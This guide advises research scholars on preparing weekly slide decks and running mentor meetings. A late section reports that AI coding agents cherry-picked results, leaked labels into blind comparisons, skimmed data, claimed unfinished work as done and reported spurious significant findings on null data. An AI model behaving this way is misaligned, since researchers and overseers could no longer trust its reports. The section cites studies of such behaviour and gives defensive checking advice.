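The summary slide comes first, when it is easiest for the mentor to change the plan. *Communication in collaborative environments*, a guide from UBC's statistics department, suggests saying what the meeting is for and what feedback would help, then asking whether anyone wants to discuss something else. If the mentor would rather talk about the control experiment, the scholar should turn to it immediately, even if that means skipping slides that took all morning to make.

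The scholar should still keep some control of the agenda. In *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors*, Benjamin (2021) warns that mentors tend to steer meetings because of their seniority, and that a mentor who hasn't heard the student's thinking may not know what the student needs to hear. If the prompt has changed since last week but the mentor skips the method because it looks the same, the scholar has to point out the change.

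The presenter next shows the most important result, first explaining what the figure shows and why that matters, then what is on each axis and what a good score would look like. For the sycophancy chart, this takes about three sentences. UBC Statistics advises against putting up a figure and going straight into its details.

If the mentor then asks whether more training data would help, the scholar goes to the backup slide with that comparison, answers, and returns to the main chart. If no slide answers the question, the scholar can say so in a few seconds and add the question to the possible next steps. Benjamin also recommends admitting when you don't understand something, and offering to look it up later if an explanation would hold everyone up.

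The last ten minutes are for choosing the next experiments. Before the call ends, the scholar repeats the agreed list aloud, and afterwards sends it to all collaborators, as UBC Statistics recommends. *Guidelines for project meetings* tells students to put this list and notes of the discussion in the same file as the slides. Students should also convince themselves that each item is worth doing, and not do it just because their supervisor told them to.

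The list then goes on the first slide of next week's deck. A scholar who did something else should say so there and explain why.

### Keeping to time

Early items tend to overrun because there seems to be plenty of time. If the mentor gets interested in the prompt and the main result takes eighteen minutes instead of twelve, the ten minutes planned for next steps shrink to four.

If the scholar presents the best result first, running out of time mostly means skipping less important ones. But the next steps come last, so they can still be skipped. The scholar and mentor could agree to turn to the next steps at minute twenty, whichever slide they are on.

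In a group meeting, a scholar who runs over takes time from those who present later. If three scholars share an hour equally and the first two each run over by five minutes, the third gets ten minutes instead of twenty. Chua and Hughes want scholars to agree on the split beforehand for this reason. Equal shares aren't always best, because someone with a failed experiment and three possible ways forward probably needs the mentor more than someone whose results came out as expected. Changing who goes first each week also helps.

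### One deck for the whole project

Chua and Hughes keep one deck per project and add each week's slides at the front. The mentor needs only one link, which opens on the newest results. Older slides are still there if someone asks what the score was before the prompt changed.

A running deck that gains six main slides and fifteen backup slides a week would have 210 slides after ten weeks, so each week's batch needs a dated title slide. The easiest arrangement is to keep each week's spare plots directly behind its main slides and put things that rarely change, such as the definition of sycophancy, at the end of the deck.

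Scholars should correct old slides by adding a dated note and leaving the original content in place. If a scholar discovers in week six that a bug inflated the score from week three, the note lets everyone see what happened. Quietly replacing the chart could leave the mentor remembering a number that no longer appears in the deck.

### Slides on the paper's story

Chua and Hughes also recommend recurring slides on the team's current story for its paper, because people often start work on the framing too late. The mentor comments on the story, new results change it, and the scholar presents the new version.

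In week four of the sycophancy project, the story might be that practice in polite disagreement makes a model less sycophantic. Suppose sycophancy then falls by 7 points in the control model, which was trained on ordinary answers, compared with 9.8 in the model trained on disagreement. Most of the improvement would then seem to come from extra training of any kind. The mentor might find that more interesting than the original story, or might think there is no longer a paper in it, and the scholar finds out which before writing a draft.

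These slides can also reveal missing experiments. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, partly because people find they need more experiments to make their point clearly. A story slide that makes a claim without a supporting plot reveals that gap earlier.

The team risks becoming attached to the story. A scholar who has presented it four weeks in a row has a reason to hope the fifth week's results fit. It helps to write on the slide which result would overturn the story.

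### How much of the week it takes

Chua spent one to two days on slides when he started, and later cut this to half a day. Perez's much lower estimate is for preparing an agenda. The table is based on a working week of five eight-hour days.

| Preparation | Time | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Perez, simple agenda | 5–10 minutes | 0.2–0.4% |
| Perez, agenda with more to explain or plot | up to 1 hour | 2.5% |
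| Chua, with practice | half a day | 10% |
| Chua, at first | 1–2 days | 20–40% |

Some of the time Chua spent making slides was research, because he would notice that his error bars were wide and he needed more samples, or that he lacked a control. Benjamin defends preparation on similar grounds, saying that research is limited "not by slow production but by clarity and vision". Perez might not accept that slow production isn't a limit, given how much weight he puts on speed.

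Spending half a day on the slides breaks even if it saves five days of misdirected work one week in ten, which seems plausible for someone new to research. Spending two days would have to save that much two weeks in five. The slides may need to help even more often than that, because the mentor might have caught the mistake anyway, and many mistakes waste a night rather than a week. A beginner also gets practice, so the first few decks are probably worth a day or two each. After that, half a day seems a sensible limit, and an hour is enough in a week with one clear result.

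Benjamin suggests preparing the slides the day before the meeting. If the scholar notices a missing control by four in the afternoon, they can have the result by eight the next morning even if the run takes sixteen hours, which is about the longest Perez recommends for frequent experiments. Making the slides an hour before the meeting leaves no time to run the control.

The commenter who warned against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes was right about most polishing. The hour is worth spending if it saves five minutes for each of twelve people, or for one mentor whose time is worth twelve times the scholar's. Few weekly meetings come close to either. A quicker way to make slides clearer is to show them to a friend, as Chua and Hughes suggest. The friend can point out unexplained terms and, if they have the same mentor, guess what the mentor will ask.

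### An account from another MATS stream

One fellow has described using a weekly deck from January to March 2026 in the stream run by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The fellow and a teammate presented in Google Slides every Thursday morning and largely followed published advice on research slides. They had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week.

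They kept a single deck with the newest slides at the front. The fellow recommends dozens of slides rather than cramming several things onto one, and adding an appendix of example prompts and training data. Three dozen slides in 55 minutes would allow about a minute and a half each, including discussion, so this works only if most slides need no more than a glance.

The fellow's week revolved around Thursday, and others in the stream said that Friday felt like limbo. The feedback was precise and very valuable, but it could be crushing to learn that a full day's work could never have succeeded. The mentors also kept encouraging the pair to be faster and more ambitious. Because a bad idea can go unnoticed for several days between weekly meetings, the fellow advises answering a mentor's Slack messages quickly, while the mentor has a moment to comment.

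The fellow regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. The same setup errors kept recurring, and the fellow had to rerun some otherwise sound experiments. A deck organised around results won't necessarily prevent this, but the scholar could add a slide of past mistakes and check it before each new run.

The account shows that the practice works for some people outside Perez's own projects, but scholars in this stream get an unusual amount of their mentors' time. Turner and Cloud describe a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes between Turner and each scholar, the team lunch, and occasional meetings with Cloud, and they contrast this with a half-hour call with a remote mentor. The fellow doesn't separate the effect of the slides from the effect of having two attentive mentors, and someone with half the time could not get through dozens of slides.

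### Checking what an AI agent has plotted

The same fellow used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all coding and found it very good at making interactive charts. It was much less reliable as a scientist. It cherry-picked results and dismissed bad ones as noise. When the fellow asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, it frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name, where the reviewer could see it. When given a large batch of responses to read, it often checked fewer than a tenth of them.

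Agents have probably made slides quicker to make since Chua and Hughes wrote in January 2025, but some of the time saved has to be spent checking. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), which is about the physical sciences, describes a similar shift from writing code to verifying it.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes these problems at greater length, drawing mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, the agents skipped difficult parts and claimed to have finished, or listed the gap as a limitation without making clear that they had skipped the work. Their write-ups sometimes convinced a second AI assigned to review them. Those models are no longer current, and the researcher thought there was about a 70% chance that these specific problems would greatly diminish within a year.

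Newer agents can still report impressive findings when there is no real effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, compared with about 5% for a valid test chosen in advance. To match those rates by chance, someone would have to pick the best of about 15 independent tests for Claude's rate and about 41 for GPT's. A scholar who asks an agent for the week's most interesting result is asking for much the same thing. Specifying the comparison before the agent sees the data is safer.

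A slide can also report a real number for the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Just searching the files for the number would have missed 87 to 95% of these errors. To show which run produced each number, the scholar should print the run's name under each chart and use the same name in the research log.

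Some agents do better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that researchers read the agents' code and raw output from two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. This surprised the researchers, and 7 of 11 people had expected p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant) or cherry-picking. But this covers only two projects, and a scholar can't tell from a tidy chart whether the agent that made it behaved as well.

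The scholar should look at the raw data before asking an agent for a summary, because someone who reads the summary first will expect to find what it describes. In the sycophancy project, this could mean reading thirty randomly chosen replies next to their scores. If one score in ten were wrong, the sample would include at least one error about 96% of the time. The scholar should also count the questions, in case some dropped out, and recalculate the main percentages from the saved results. If the next month's work depends on a chart, it is worth asking the agent for one short script that reproduces it, and reading the whole script.

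### How weekly decks go wrong

Sometimes a scholar spends so much time polishing slides that they run few or no new experiments. The mentor may then see last week's results reformatted, or learn that nothing ran overnight because the scholar was adjusting the layout. It helps to set a time limit for making slides and to start the next experiment before opening them. For experiments that take eight hours or more, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends having something running at least half the time.

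A mentor should also be suspicious if a scholar reports only successes for three weeks in a row. The scholar may be leaving out failures to make a good impression, and then nobody can help fix them. Perez tells researchers that every experiment is a win if they learn from it, but a nervous beginner may need more than encouragement. The summary slide could include a line such as "ten setups tried, two worked, the rest in backup", and the mentor could ask about one of the eight that failed before praising the two that worked.

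If the mentor spends the first ten minutes asking which model was used or what a label means, the slides need more context. A scholar can test for this by rereading the deck from a month ago. If the scholar can no longer follow a slide, a mentor with four other projects probably couldn't follow it at the time.

A lively, friendly meeting can also end without a decision. The scholar may notice only the next morning, when it isn't clear what to run or two collaborators have started different experiments. This can happen because time ran out or because the scholar asked for "any thoughts". It works better to ask a specific question, such as whether to train the control or run the new seeds tonight, and to say which one will go ahead if nobody objects.
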